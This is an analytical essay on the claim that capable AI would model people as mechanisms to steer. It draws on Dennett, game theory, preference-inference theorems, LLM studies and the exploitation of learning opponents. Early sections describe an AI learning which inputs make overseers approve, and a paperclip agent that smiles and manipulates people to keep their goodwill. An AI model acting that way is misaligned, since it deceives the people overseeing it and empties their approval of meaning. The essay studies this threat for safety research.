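# Modelling other minds as mechanisms to be steered

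## What the assumption says

Anyone who deals with other people has to predict what they will do, and can do so in more than one way. For example, a buyer who wants a low price from a supplier can ask what she is after and work out which offer would be worth her while. He can also check his notes of earlier talks, find that she gives way on price late in the day, when she is tired, and ask for a meeting at six in the evening. He treats her as someone who acts for reasons when he works from her aims, but more like a piece of equipment whose output depends on the hour when he works from his notes.

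Much writing on the risks of artificial intelligence assumes that any sufficiently capable mind would deal with everyone the way the buyer does when he works from his notes. It would learn which inputs produce which behaviour, then supply the inputs. This matters because many plans for controlling an AI system rely on a person to approve what it does, correct it or switch it off. If the system can work out what makes that person approve, the approval may be poor evidence that the system deserves it. The question is older than AI, and most of the terms for discussing it come from game theory and the philosophy of mind.

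### Goals, strategies and a tired supplier

A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for the outcomes an agent likes better. A rational agent here is one that picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability the agent assigns to that outcome. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation. Game theorists call much the same thing a strategy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game by its players, the strategies open to each of them, and a payoff function for each, which records how that player values the consequences. A best response is a strategy that serves a player at least as well as any other, given the other players' strategies. If every player's strategy is a best response to the others, the strategies form an equilibrium, and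 no player gains by changing only their own.

Suppose the goods are worth 120 to the buyer, another customer has offered the supplier 96, and the buyer can make one final offer, of either 100 or 92. A supplier who cares only about money accepts 100 and refuses 92, whatever the hour of the meeting. The buyer's best response is to offer 100, for a gain of 20, and the two strategies form an equilibrium.

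Suppose that, according to the notes, she accepts 92 eight times out of ten after a long day. An evening offer of 92 then has an expected gain of 0.8 × (120 − 92) = 22.4, which is more than 20. (This holds for any chance of acceptance above 20/28, or about 71%.) Her other customer is still there in the evening and she still knows about him, so the buyer gains the extra 2.4 only because she doesn't do what would serve her. One could instead suppose that by evening she mainly wants to go home, in which case accepting does serve her. Whether such an explanation is always available is a serious difficulty for anyone who attributes rationality to people at all.

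### Three stances and two kinds of model

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the standard account of these ways of predicting. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three "stances" that someone playing chess against a computer might adopt.

A player who takes the physical stance starts with the state of the hardware and applies the laws of nature, tracing the energy through the circuits until the machine prints a move. Dennett thought this would be pointless labour, though it would work in principle. The physical stance is also the only one from which anyone can predict a breakdown.

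From the design stance, the player ignores the physics and relies on what the parts are for. Someone who has the program can predict the reply by following its instructions, as long as nothing malfunctions.

A player who takes the intentional stance also assumes that the computer is well designed. He ascribes goals and information to it and asks which move would be most rational given those goals and that information. Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for their own designers to follow using the design stance, and Dennett concluded that a human opponent's best hope was to treat the machine rather like an intelligent person.

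The intentional stance is convenient, but it fails wherever the design is poor. In Dennett's account, people start by presuming that a new acquaintance is rational, and if he does something odd, they first suppose that he misheard or wanted something else. As the oddities pile up, these explanations become more cumbersome, and eventually people drop the presumption of rationality and go back to the design stance. Dennett's example is an asylum attendant who manages a patient who obsessively resists every suggestion. The attendant uses what experience has taught about how the patient responds, which Dennett found "radically unlike normal interpersonal relations".

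For dealings between agents, we need to distinguish only two kinds of model. A *rational-agent model* predicts that someone will do what best serves their goals, given their beliefs. This is the intentional stance, under which Dennett placed game theory and economics because both presuppose rational players. A *process model* predicts someone's behaviour from inputs, by cause and effect, whether or not the behaviour serves their goals. It covers the physical stance and, a little loosely, the design stance, which still refers to what the parts are for but does not require the whole to act sensibly. It also covers plain statistics like those in the buyer's notes, which are useful even to someone who doesn't know why the supplier tires.

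Engineers build both kinds of model into software. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) surveys the methods that programs use to predict other programs and people. In policy reconstruction, the programmer chooses a structure for the model and fits it to the other agent's observed actions, without needing any view about what that agent wants. The fitted model gives the probability P(a | H) that the agent takes action a after a history H of observations. The classic example, "fictitious play", dates from 1951 and counts how often the other player has made each move. Some later programs represent an opponent as a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed list of internal states, and revise the automaton whenever it fails to predict a move.

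In a variant called utility reconstruction, the program assumes that the other agent is maximising some unknown utility function. It infers the function from the agent's actions and predicts the next action by maximising that function from the agent's point of view.

This assumption can help the program predict behaviour from less data and in unfamiliar situations. A model built purely from observed frequencies can need an enormous amount of data. If behaviour depends on the last ten observations, and each can take five values, there are up to 5¹⁰ separate distributions to learn, or nearly ten million. Such a model may also be unable to predict behaviour in a situation that has never come up, whereas someone who knows what a player wants can make a guess. The two approaches can also be combined, as in a poker program by Ganzfried and Sandholm that Albrecht and Stone describe. It starts with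 an equilibrium strategy as its model of the opponent, then gradually adjusts that model towards what the opponent actually does.

### Prediction, use and regard

Those who talk of "seeing people as machines" tend to conflate three questions: which kind of model best predicts a person, what the predictor does with the prediction, and whether the predictor regards the person as someone who counts morally or merely as part of the surroundings.

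The answer to the question about prediction depends on the predictor's purposes and abilities. Dennett called the choice of stance pragmatic. Without contradicting himself, the same person can take the intentional stance towards a computer while playing against it, the design stance while reprogramming it and the physical stance while repairing it. A predictor with far more computing power might find the design stance workable where people have to use the intentional one.

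Here, *steering* means choosing what another agent sees or undergoes in order to bring about a particular belief or choice in it. The term is neutral, so the buyer steers the supplier by making a fair offer as well as by scheduling a late meeting. *Manipulation* is objectionable steering, though philosophers disagree about what makes it objectionable. Using either kind of model doesn't commit a person to manipulation. For example, a mediator who reads the buyer's notes might move the talks to ten in the morning so that nobody signs something they will regret.

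A swindler can make good use of a rational-agent model. In *Conditions of Personhood*, Dennett passed on a tip for forgers of antique furniture, which is to drill a conspicuous hole right through the finished table with a modern electric drill. The trick works only on buyers who can reason, as an expert would, that nobody would drill such an ugly hole without a purpose, so the table must have been in use in somebody's home, and so the dealer did not have it made for the shop.

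It can even be unclear which kind of model an agent is using. Dennett quotes a letter from Peter Ashley, whose dog wanted the chair he was sitting in. When whimpering failed, she scratched at the front door, and when Ashley got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. She may have meant him to believe that she wanted to go out, or she may only have learned that scratching makes him walk to the door. Either would explain how she got the chair, but Dennett thought the second hypothesis was more modest if she usually scratched to get the door opened.

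The question of regard is most often treated as part of the others. The philosopher P. F. Strawson contrasted taking part in a human relationship with what he called the objective attitude. He held that if we take a wholly objective attitude towards someone, we can fight or negotiate with them but can at most pretend to reason with them. In *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973), Dennett objected that Strawson had joined two choices that are "logically distinct", the choice to predict a thing as rational and the choice to give it moral standing. A hunter may successfully model a tiger as a rational agent, by asking what he would do if somebody were hunting him, and still intend to shoot it.

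Dennett held that moral commitment to someone requires taking the intentional stance toward them, and that a gardener's care for his flowers, however tender, is not moral commitment. If he is right, a mind that modelled people only as processes could look after them but could not regard them as persons.

### The argument

The clearest source of the assumption is *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk. He thought a brain was too complex for people to work out from scratch, as they might work out gravity or a car, so they predict other people by making their own brains behave similarly. He called this empathy. Sympathy is the tendency to wince when someone else winces, and he suggested that evolution added it to empathy because it helped people look after relatives and keep allies.

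An AI need not share either arrangement. It could build a separate model of a person that runs on quite different algorithms and leaves its own state undisturbed. Yudkowsky imagined an agent that wants only paperclips and is not yet powerful enough to ignore humanity. It predicts how people will react to various stimuli and does whatever will make them well disposed to it later, including smiling if that helps. He wrote that to such an agent, people are "just machines with pressable buttons". He advised readers who want to see themselves as the agent does to imagine a woodsaw with levers, some of which release coins while others might fire a bullet. The machine has an internal state, so the levers have to be pulled in the right order, but there is nothing more to understand about it.

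The claim's intended scope is less clear. In Yudkowsky's *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), "minds-in-general" means every mind that could exist. He pictured all of humanity as a tiny dot inside a region of smarter minds that would still be recognisably people. A larger region around that one contains whatever those minds might grow into, and the rest of the space includes AIs stranger than any of these. He suggested that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia, and he warned against generalising over the whole space.

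Later statements of the assumption are narrower. The LessWrong wiki's summary of *Sympathetic Minds* limits it to most AIs that maximise expected utility, which would regard other agents as "a special case of complex systems to be modeled or optimized". Byrnes, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), links ruthlessness to AI that gets its results by searching for actions that fulfil its desires.

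None of these authors sets the reasoning out in numbered steps. Put that way, it runs roughly as follows.

1. What an agent wants depends on what other minds do.
2. An agent can model the behaviour of those minds as cause and effect.
3. Such a model reveals profitable ways of changing their behaviour that a rational-agent model misses.
4. Nothing in capability itself rules those ways out.

Therefore, a capable mind treats other minds as systems to be steered.

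Premise 1 gives the agent a reason to take an interest in anyone. The paperclip agent needs people to cooperate, or at least not to interfere, as the buyer needs the supplier's signature. The argument would not apply to an agent that wanted nothing other minds could affect, or to one powerful enough to ignore them.

Premise 2 has a weak reading and a strong one. The weak reading is that other minds are physical things, so a causal account of them exists whether or not anybody can use it. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* recounts a similar thought experiment from Dennett's later essay *True Believers*, in which superintelligent Martians predict human society particle by particle and never ascribe a belief to anyone. The strong reading is that a real agent, with limited data and computing power, can build a causal model good enough to act on.

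Premise 3 requires the other minds to be *exploitable*, meaning that they predictably fall short of best play in a way that another player can gain from. The supplier is exploitable at six in the evening. Early chess programs chose moves by the minimax principle, which guards against a flawless opponent, and Albrecht and Stone report that researchers soon saw that a program could do better by exploiting the known limitations of real players. Dennett pointed out that the designer of an early chess program could exploit flaws he knew it had from the start of a game. An opponent who assumed the program was rational would have had to discover those flaws by playing.

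Premise 4 is that capability would not in itself give a mind the scruples or sympathy that might restrain it, though a capable mind might have them. The buyer may think it shabby to wear the supplier down, or may simply like her, but these are facts about his values and have no obvious connection with his skill at prediction.

The conclusion does not follow from these four premises alone, since an agent may pass up a profitable course even when nothing forbids it. The argument also needs the premise that the agent takes whichever available course best serves its goals. That is true by definition of the paperclip agent, which chooses whatever leads to the most expected paperclips, but it needs a separate argument for any other kind of mind. With this premise added, it follows that the agent puts the fair price and the six o'clock meeting on the same list of options and chooses between them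 by their effects on what it wants. This is a much stronger claim than that capable minds will try to influence each other, since every honest offer is already an attempt to influence someone.

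## Can a rational agent be told from a mechanism?

The supplier who accepts 92 when she is tired one evening, though another customer would pay her 96, may think going home is worth losing 4. If an explanation like this is always available, watching her cannot settle whether she is a rational agent with an odd preference or a mechanism with a weak spot. Both descriptions may be true of her.

### What the Martians miss

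In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) thought that one person could be described both as a rational agent and as a mechanism, and defended this view against an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Nozick imagined Martians who predict human society particle by particle and see people the way engineers see thermostats. His example raises the question of whether people have beliefs at all from the Martians' point of view.

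Dennett imagined Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords as he telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But the stockbroker could have moved his fingers in countless other ways, or a colleague could have placed the order, and the effect on the market would have been the same. Dennett argued that Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern in the world, which only a description in terms of beliefs and desires picks out.

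He also imagined a contest in which a Martian and a human both watch a Mrs Gardner answer the telephone and learn that someone is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner. She asks for a bottle of wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after working out, among many other things, that the car will brake at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. If the Martian had no notion of beliefs and desires, the human's success would look like magic to him.

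Describing something in terms of beliefs and desires is not always useful. A lecturer could say that his lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This would correctly predict that the lectern will stay put, but the lecturer already knew that. Dennett concluded that people can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

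Treating a system as a rational agent may fail to predict its behaviour in new situations, even if it has worked well so far. In a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that arguments about AI risk concern behaviour in circumstances nobody has observed. He wrote that we need more than past predictive success to expect a system to keep pursuing a goal in those circumstances, such as knowledge of how the system works inside.

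### People who make mistakes

Dennett admitted that the intentional stance gives no clear answer about what people believe when they deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs. In such cases, he thought there was "no fact of the matter" about exactly what they believe and want.

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, objected that ordinary life is full of such people and that nobody finds them hard to describe. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him the wrong change, Stich assumes that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that he is a cheat or thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents. An astronaut sends his craft into a spin because he forgot to allow for an asteroid that he could see through the window. A man who knows that one taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives buys a chocolate bar and eats it anyway. These explanations all mention beliefs or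 desires, and all include a failure of reasoning or will. None of them makes sense if only an ideally rational agent can have beliefs and desires.

Stich found two replies in Dennett's work. The uncompromising one is to give up the intentional stance whenever someone is irrational and go back to the design stance. The milder one is to start from an ideally rational agent and then add whatever failings of memory or reasoning best fit the person. Stich preferred the milder reply but saw no need to start from an ideal agent. He thought people measure each other against themselves, so they easily understand mistakes they might have made and are baffled by other mistakes. He imagined a factory worker called Otto who has memorised the rule that a flashing red light means he must order an evacuation. If Otto saw the light flash and remembered the rule, but claimed it never occurred to him to give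 the order, most people would look for a hidden motive.

The objection doesn't undermine the stockbroker's pattern, but it does make the two kinds of model harder to distinguish. A buyer who thinks "She forgets about her other customer when she is tired" ascribes a belief to the supplier and also identifies tiredness as the input that makes her forget it.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

An observer who allows for mistakes must infer both what someone wants and how well they pursue it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether behaviour can reveal both.

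Armstrong and Mindermann represent what a person wants by a reward function R, which gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. A *planner*, p, is whatever turns her reward function into a policy, including all her biases and mistakes. The pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is her actual policy. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume the observer knows the whole policy, so there is nothing more to learn by watching her.

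Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. So behaviour by itself rules out no reward function, and anyone who wants to help the agent can choose badly as a result. The regret of a course of action is the gap between its value and the value of the best one available. Using a result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the helper does, the regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible.

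A planner that ignores its own goals looks like a cheat, and the natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing in question. They then build three "degenerate" pairs out of the policy itself:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces π whatever she wants.
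- Her reward is 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and her planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- Her reward is −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and her planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The degenerate pairs are all about as simple as a compatible pair can be. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair gives the policy π. This takes one short instruction, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. Building a degenerate pair from π also takes only a few instructions. If K is complexity and D is a degenerate pair, then K(D) ≤ K(p, R) + c for every compatible pair (p, R), where c is a constant that depends on the programming language. The result requires a reasonable language, in which c is small, because a contrived one could give any chosen pair a program one character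 long.

Let −p be the planner that treats any reward R as p would treat −R. Then −p applied to −R produces the same behaviour π as p applied to R. So for any sensible account of a person, there is another of about the same complexity that fits her behaviour equally well, but on which she wants exactly the opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though only as a conjecture, that the sensible account is more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to include the size of every bias, such as how far an irrelevant number like the last digits of someone's social security number shifts the price they will pay, and why this seems to happen more with chocolate than with wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, so the policy alone can't supply all of this information. Even if the conjecture is false, the sensible account is only as simple as its rivals, including its own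 opposite, so a preference for simplicity still can't pick it out.

### A woman who eats cake

Suppose a woman eats cake every evening and walks to work every morning. Each row of this table explains both habits.

| Explanation | Reward for eating cake / leaving it | Reward for walking / taking the bus | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good planner who likes cake | 1 / −1 | 1 / −1 | Higher reward | More cake and good shoes |
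| Weak-willed planner who wants to be thin | −1 / 1 | 1 / −1 | Higher reward, unless cake is within reach | No cake in the house and good shoes |
| Perverse planner who hates cake | −1 / 1 | −1 / 1 | Lower reward | No cake in the house and a bus pass |

A friend who takes her for a good planner will bring cake. If she is weak-willed, she gets −1 each evening instead of 1, the largest loss possible with these rewards.

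If the friend asks her, her answer is one more action that the policy already covers. Suppose she says that she wishes she could stop. She might be a good planner who likes cake and enjoys sounding virtuous, or a perverse planner who says whatever serves her worst. Nobody would believe either story, but the theorem implies that their disbelief must rest on something besides her behaviour.

A baker who wants to sell her cake needs to know only that she eats cake when it is within reach, which is true in all three rows, so he doesn't have to choose between them. Similarly, the buyer can collect his extra 2.4 without deciding whether the supplier is worn down or just keen to get home. Steering someone requires only a good prediction of what they will do, whereas helping them requires a view about what they want. Calling someone exploitable also requires such a view, because it means that they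 fall short of best play, and what counts as best depends on their goals. In chess the rules settle the goal, so a programmer can call a program exploitable without having to infer its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann use planner-reward pairs to define when a machine overrides a person's preferences.

### What could narrow it down

People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some beliefs about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that nobody could have learned these beliefs from observation alone. They call them *normative assumptions* and compare the argument to Hume's point that what ought to be cannot be derived from what is.

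Dennett thought that radically different interpretations were a practically negligible worry for human beings, but his method already contains a normative assumption. He tells the interpreter to ascribe the desires that a system *ought* to have, starting with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. An interpreter who follows this rule never considers the perverse planner.

Programs that infer goals from behaviour need assumptions too, and a common one is that people choose noisily, with the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value. Some models of whether a machine should let a person switch it off make a similar assumption. Someone who chooses this way makes mistakes but picks the better of two options more than half the time. If the woman wanted to leave the cake, she would therefore eat it less than half the time, and the chance of her eating it on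 thirty evenings in a row would be below one in a billion. The program therefore concludes that she likes cake. Because human error is often systematic, Armstrong and Mindermann consider noise an inadequate account of it.

A better program could learn the systematic errors from data. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues that infers people's preferences along with particular biases, such as hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply at first as the delay grows, then more gently. Suppose a benefit or harm of size V, D days away, feels like V/(1 + D). The cake brings 6 units of pleasure at once and 10 of regret the next day. With the cake in front of her, the woman values eating it at 6 − 10/2 = 1, so she eats. If she decides a day in advance, she values it at 6/2 − 10/3, or about −0.3, so she doesn't order one for tomorrow. One formula explains both choices and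 makes further predictions, which is more than the degenerate pairs offer. It still treats her evening choice as the mistake, though the same data would also fit the claim that her tastes change between morning and evening. The program gives the first reading because its author listed hyperbolic discounting as a possible bias.

Preferences inferred in one setting do not always carry over to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated language models' preferences together with their departures from good decision-making, based on the models' answers to direct questions about their preferences. The researchers then used these estimates to predict the models' choices in the last round of several games, where no player has later moves to consider. In every game, every language model earned more for itself than its answers had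 implied.

Another reply is that many apparent biases are a good use of limited thought. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) surveys several versions of this idea. Herbert Simon's *bounded rationality* describes people who take the first option that is good enough. An agent with *bounded optimality* chooses as well as any agent could with the same computing resources. On such a view, the supplier who accepts 92 loses only 4, and if avoiding the effort of comparing offers at the end of a long day is worth more to her than that, she is right not to bother. This account can be tested to some degree, because accepting an evening offer of 80 would lose her 16, and she ought to start comparing offers again. But the value she places on avoiding effort is one more hidden quantity that someone has to infer from her behaviour.

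Armstrong and Mindermann consider this approach extremely difficult in practice, and object that it assumes humans aim at roughly what evolution selects for. Stich had made a related point about beliefs, that evolution can favour what looks like poor reasoning. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids every similar food will hold many false beliefs about what is poisonous, but may live longer as a result.

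One can also examine the agent's internal workings. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a strong hand at poker, but Bob has been betting as if his were stronger. She calls. She may want his money and expect to win because of the cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because of his confidence. These goals are opposites, but either would explain the call. Reading the algorithm she follows would show which goal she has, provided that the variable labelled as her chance of winning really stands for that. With a brain, someone would first have to work out what the variables stand for.

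### Agents and devices

Even if a system can always be described both ways, we can still ask which description fits better. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this question into a calculation. In their sense, a *device* is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, while an *agent* has a goal and mostly takes the best actions for reaching it. They give the two hypotheses equal prior probability, then calculate the average likelihood of the observed actions over all the devices they allow (M_d) and over all the agents (M_g). By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is M_g / (M_g + M_d).

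The test used a triangle, which could be either a device or an agent, moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device can react only to its own last move and what is in the next square, which still allows more than 10¹⁴ possible rules. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons and sometimes makes a wrong move.

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device hypothesis was favoured by more than 200 million to 1. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent hypothesis was favoured by about 900 to 1. In another run, the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36. The agent hypothesis was still favoured by nearly 100,000 to 1, because a simple reactive rule would hardly ever reach that balloon.

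In the most telling run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device hypothesis fitted far better if agents had to keep the same goal throughout, but the agent hypothesis fitted much better once Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally. The triangle's movements were the same in both calculations, so the result depended on which agents the observer considered.

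The test gets around the theorem about planners and rewards by allowing only four goals and only random mistakes, which excludes a triangle that hates balloons and perversely runs towards them. Orseau and colleagues accept that every physical system can be described as an agent or as a mechanism, and they call the resulting probability subjective. They also don't take a simple mechanism inside a system as evidence against agency. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves merely reacts to the board, yet describing it mechanically means listing an enormous number of weights, while the description "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) noted that the test had been tried only in small grids and attempted something similar in more complex environments.

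### How rational do language models take people to be?

One premise of the argument for steering is that a capable predictor will notice where people fall short of rationality. Researchers can test this by asking language models to predict what people will do and comparing the predictions with what people did.

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models to predict which gamble a participant would choose, given options such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. The problems came from a collection of 13,006, and at least 15 people had faced each one, five times each. The researchers used the 9,831 problems that showed people all the probabilities and gave them feedback.

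When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning before predicting people's choices between gambles, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with choosing the gamble that had the higher expected value. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with choosing that gamble. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and people's actual choices was 0.61. Llama-3-8B, the smallest model, had a weaker tendency to predict the choice with the higher expected value, with a correlation of 0.57.

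Reasoning seems to have made the problem worse. It raised the correlation between GPT-4-Turbo's predictions and expected value from 0.41 to 0.93. The correlation with people's real choices rose only from 0.60 to 0.64, and the average squared error increased. The predictions made without reasoning weren't good psychology either, since some of them seemed to ignore the probabilities altogether. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

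In a second experiment, with 47 observations, the task was to infer a person's preferences from their choices. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.95 with those of a model that assumes people choose rationally, and 0.97 with the inferences people make. Liu and colleagues note that people, like the models, interpret others as more rational than they are. They suggest that books and articles may give language models a flattering picture of human reasoning, because editors have already removed many of the mistakes.

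Those models date from 2024. Several newer studies measure what language models choose for themselves. This is a different question, although GPT-4o gave similar results when Liu and colleagues had it choose in a participant's place. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 took a gamble 99.2% of the time when the gamble's expected value was higher than that of the sure option, and 2.6% of the time when it was lower. For the older GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 82.9% and 53.6%. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise found that reasoning models maximise expected gains unless their instructions suggest otherwise. But the trend does not hold for every task. Bini and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, though they often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs.

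A model may make the same choices as people for different reasons. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) ran 140,000 trials in which 12 models chose between a standard product and a premium one. The average model was more than twice as likely to pick the premium product after a cue that suggested a treat as after a practical cue, and people shift in the same direction. According to the theory the researchers were testing, people do this because they care more about quality and less about price when they are in the mood for a treat. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes. A model that predicted shoppers by imagining itself in the shop, as Yudkowsky thought people predict each other, could therefore be right about the effect of a gift card and wrong about the effect of a price rise.

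Training on human choices makes models much better at predicting them. Liu and colleagues report that Peterson and colleagues captured people's decisions in the same collection of gambles with fairly simple machine-learning models in 2021, and that Binz and Schulz later did about as well by fine-tuning a language model on that collection. Without such fine-tuning, the internal representations of LLaMA-1-65B predicted risky choices poorly. Human data may not be the only way to improve these predictions. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) instead trained a language model on calculations of expected value, and used its internal representations to predict how people weigh risk and delay.

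So these systems' tendency to overestimate how rational people are looks more like a default than a limit on what they can learn. For simple gambles, at least, a machine can build a process model of human choice that predicts better than assuming people are rational. But it had thousands of problems to learn from, and its data recorded the proportion of people who took each gamble, whereas the buyer needed to know what one particular supplier would do at six in the evening.

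## When treating another player as a process pays

Predicting someone better is useful only if you can gain something by acting on the prediction. One premise of the argument for steering is that you often can, because a model of cause and effect lets you find moves that gain more than those you would find with a rational-agent model. Games are a good test of this because their rules fix the payoffs, so we can calculate what a player gains from knowing how the other one works.

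### A predictable opponent

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win count as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. In equilibrium, both players choose each move a third of the time. A player who does this earns 0 a round on average whatever her opponent does, so she doesn't need to model him.

Suppose he plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so if she always plays paper, she earns an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round. She would miss this gain if she modelled him as a rational agent and predicted equilibrium play. But always playing paper makes her predictable too. If he switches to scissors, she loses 1 a round, which cancels her average gain from four earlier rounds.

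She can limit the damage by playing paper in a random 20% of rounds and her equilibrium strategy in the rest. She then earns 0.05 a round against the opponent she expects and loses at most 0.2 a round against any other. Both figures are a fifth of what they would be if she always played paper.

*Safe exploitation* is a stricter compromise. A strategy is safe if its expected total is at least what equilibrium play guarantees, whatever the opponent does. A safe player can still exploit an opponent, but she can risk only what the opponent's mistakes have already given her. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors she can't exploit anyone, because equilibrium play scores 0 on average against every move, so no mistake gives her anything to risk. She can't risk her lucky wins either, because they only make up for equally likely losses.

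Adding a fourth move, pencil, which loses to the other three, doesn't change the equilibrium, but an opponent who plays pencil gives her 1 for certain. She can risk that 1 by playing paper in the next round. Even if he plays scissors, her total over the two rounds is no worse than equilibrium play guarantees.

In practice, players' moves are often partly predictable. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2014) describes a program that beat the top entries from a rock-paper-scissors programming competition without knowing their strategies in advance. The method represents an agent's best action separately from how the agent is likely to act.

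### Leading a learner

An opponent who learns from experience ought to be harder to exploit than one who plays rock half the time forever. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) examines how much harder, using repeated games between a learner that follows a learning algorithm and an "optimizer" that knows what kind of algorithm the learner uses.

A learner's *regret* is how much better it would have done by playing the best single action in every round, given what the other player did. A *no-regret* algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so its regret per round tends to zero. For example, its regret might be 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million.

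Several popular no-regret algorithms are also *mean-based*. They track the total each action would have earned so far and rarely play an action whose total is far below another's. An algorithm is γ-mean-based if it plays an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's total is more than γT below another's. It is mean-based if γ can shrink to zero as T grows.

The running totals are therefore almost enough to predict the learner's next move. Deng and colleagues treat them as the learner's state. If the learner has N actions, the state is a point with N coordinates, and the space divides into N regions according to which action is in the lead. Each move by the optimizer pushes the point in a known direction, so finding the best way to play against the learner becomes a problem in control theory, like finding the best route for a vehicle, and the optimizer doesn't need to work out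 which reply would serve the learner best.

The *Stackelberg value* is the most a player can get by committing to a strategy first when the other replies with its own best choice. It serves as a benchmark for what the optimizer could get from a rational opponent. Under mild conditions, the optimizer can get at least close to this much per round from any no-regret learner. It can do so by repeating the strategy it would have committed to, adjusted slightly so that the reply the optimizer wants is strictly better for the learner than any other.

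Deng and colleagues found a game in which the optimizer can do much better. Each cell of this table gives the optimizer's payoff first and the learner's second, and ε is a small positive number.

| Optimizer's move | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, which would give it 2. But if it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, which gives the optimizer −2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, no reply gives it more than 0 on average. So the Stackelberg value is 0, which the optimizer gets by randomizing equally between Top and Bottom while the learner plays Right.

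Suppose instead that the optimizer plays Top for the first 500 of 1,000 rounds and Bottom for the other 500. Let ε be 0.01, and let the learner always play whichever action has the highest running total.

| Running total for each action | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 500 rounds of Top | 5 | −500 | 0 |
| After 5 rounds of Bottom | 0 | −495 | 0 |
| After 500 rounds of Bottom | −495 | 0 | 0 |

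The learner plays Left for about the first 505 rounds, and the optimizer gets nothing. Right then has the highest total payoff for the learner, who plays it for the remaining 495 rounds or so, each of which gives the optimizer 2. The optimizer ends with about 990, or almost 1 per round. Throughout the second half, the learner's best reply is Mid, but Mid did so badly in the first half that its total doesn't catch up with Right's until the game is over. Deng and colleagues prove that the same plan gets the optimizer about 1 per round against every mean-based learner when T is large.

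Treating the learner as a process clearly helps the optimizer here. An optimizer that expected the learner to play its best reply would never play Bottom 500 times in a row, because it would expect to lose 2 each time.

Yet the learner has almost no regret, the usual standard for judging it, because it has earned about 0 and the best single action would also have earned 0.

### A defence that needs no model of the other player

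*Swap regret* is a more demanding standard. For each action, we take the rounds in which the learner played it and work out how much more the best replacement would have earned in those rounds, then add up the results. In the example, the learner played Right about 495 times, always against Bottom. Mid would have earned 1 each time, so the swap regret is about 495.

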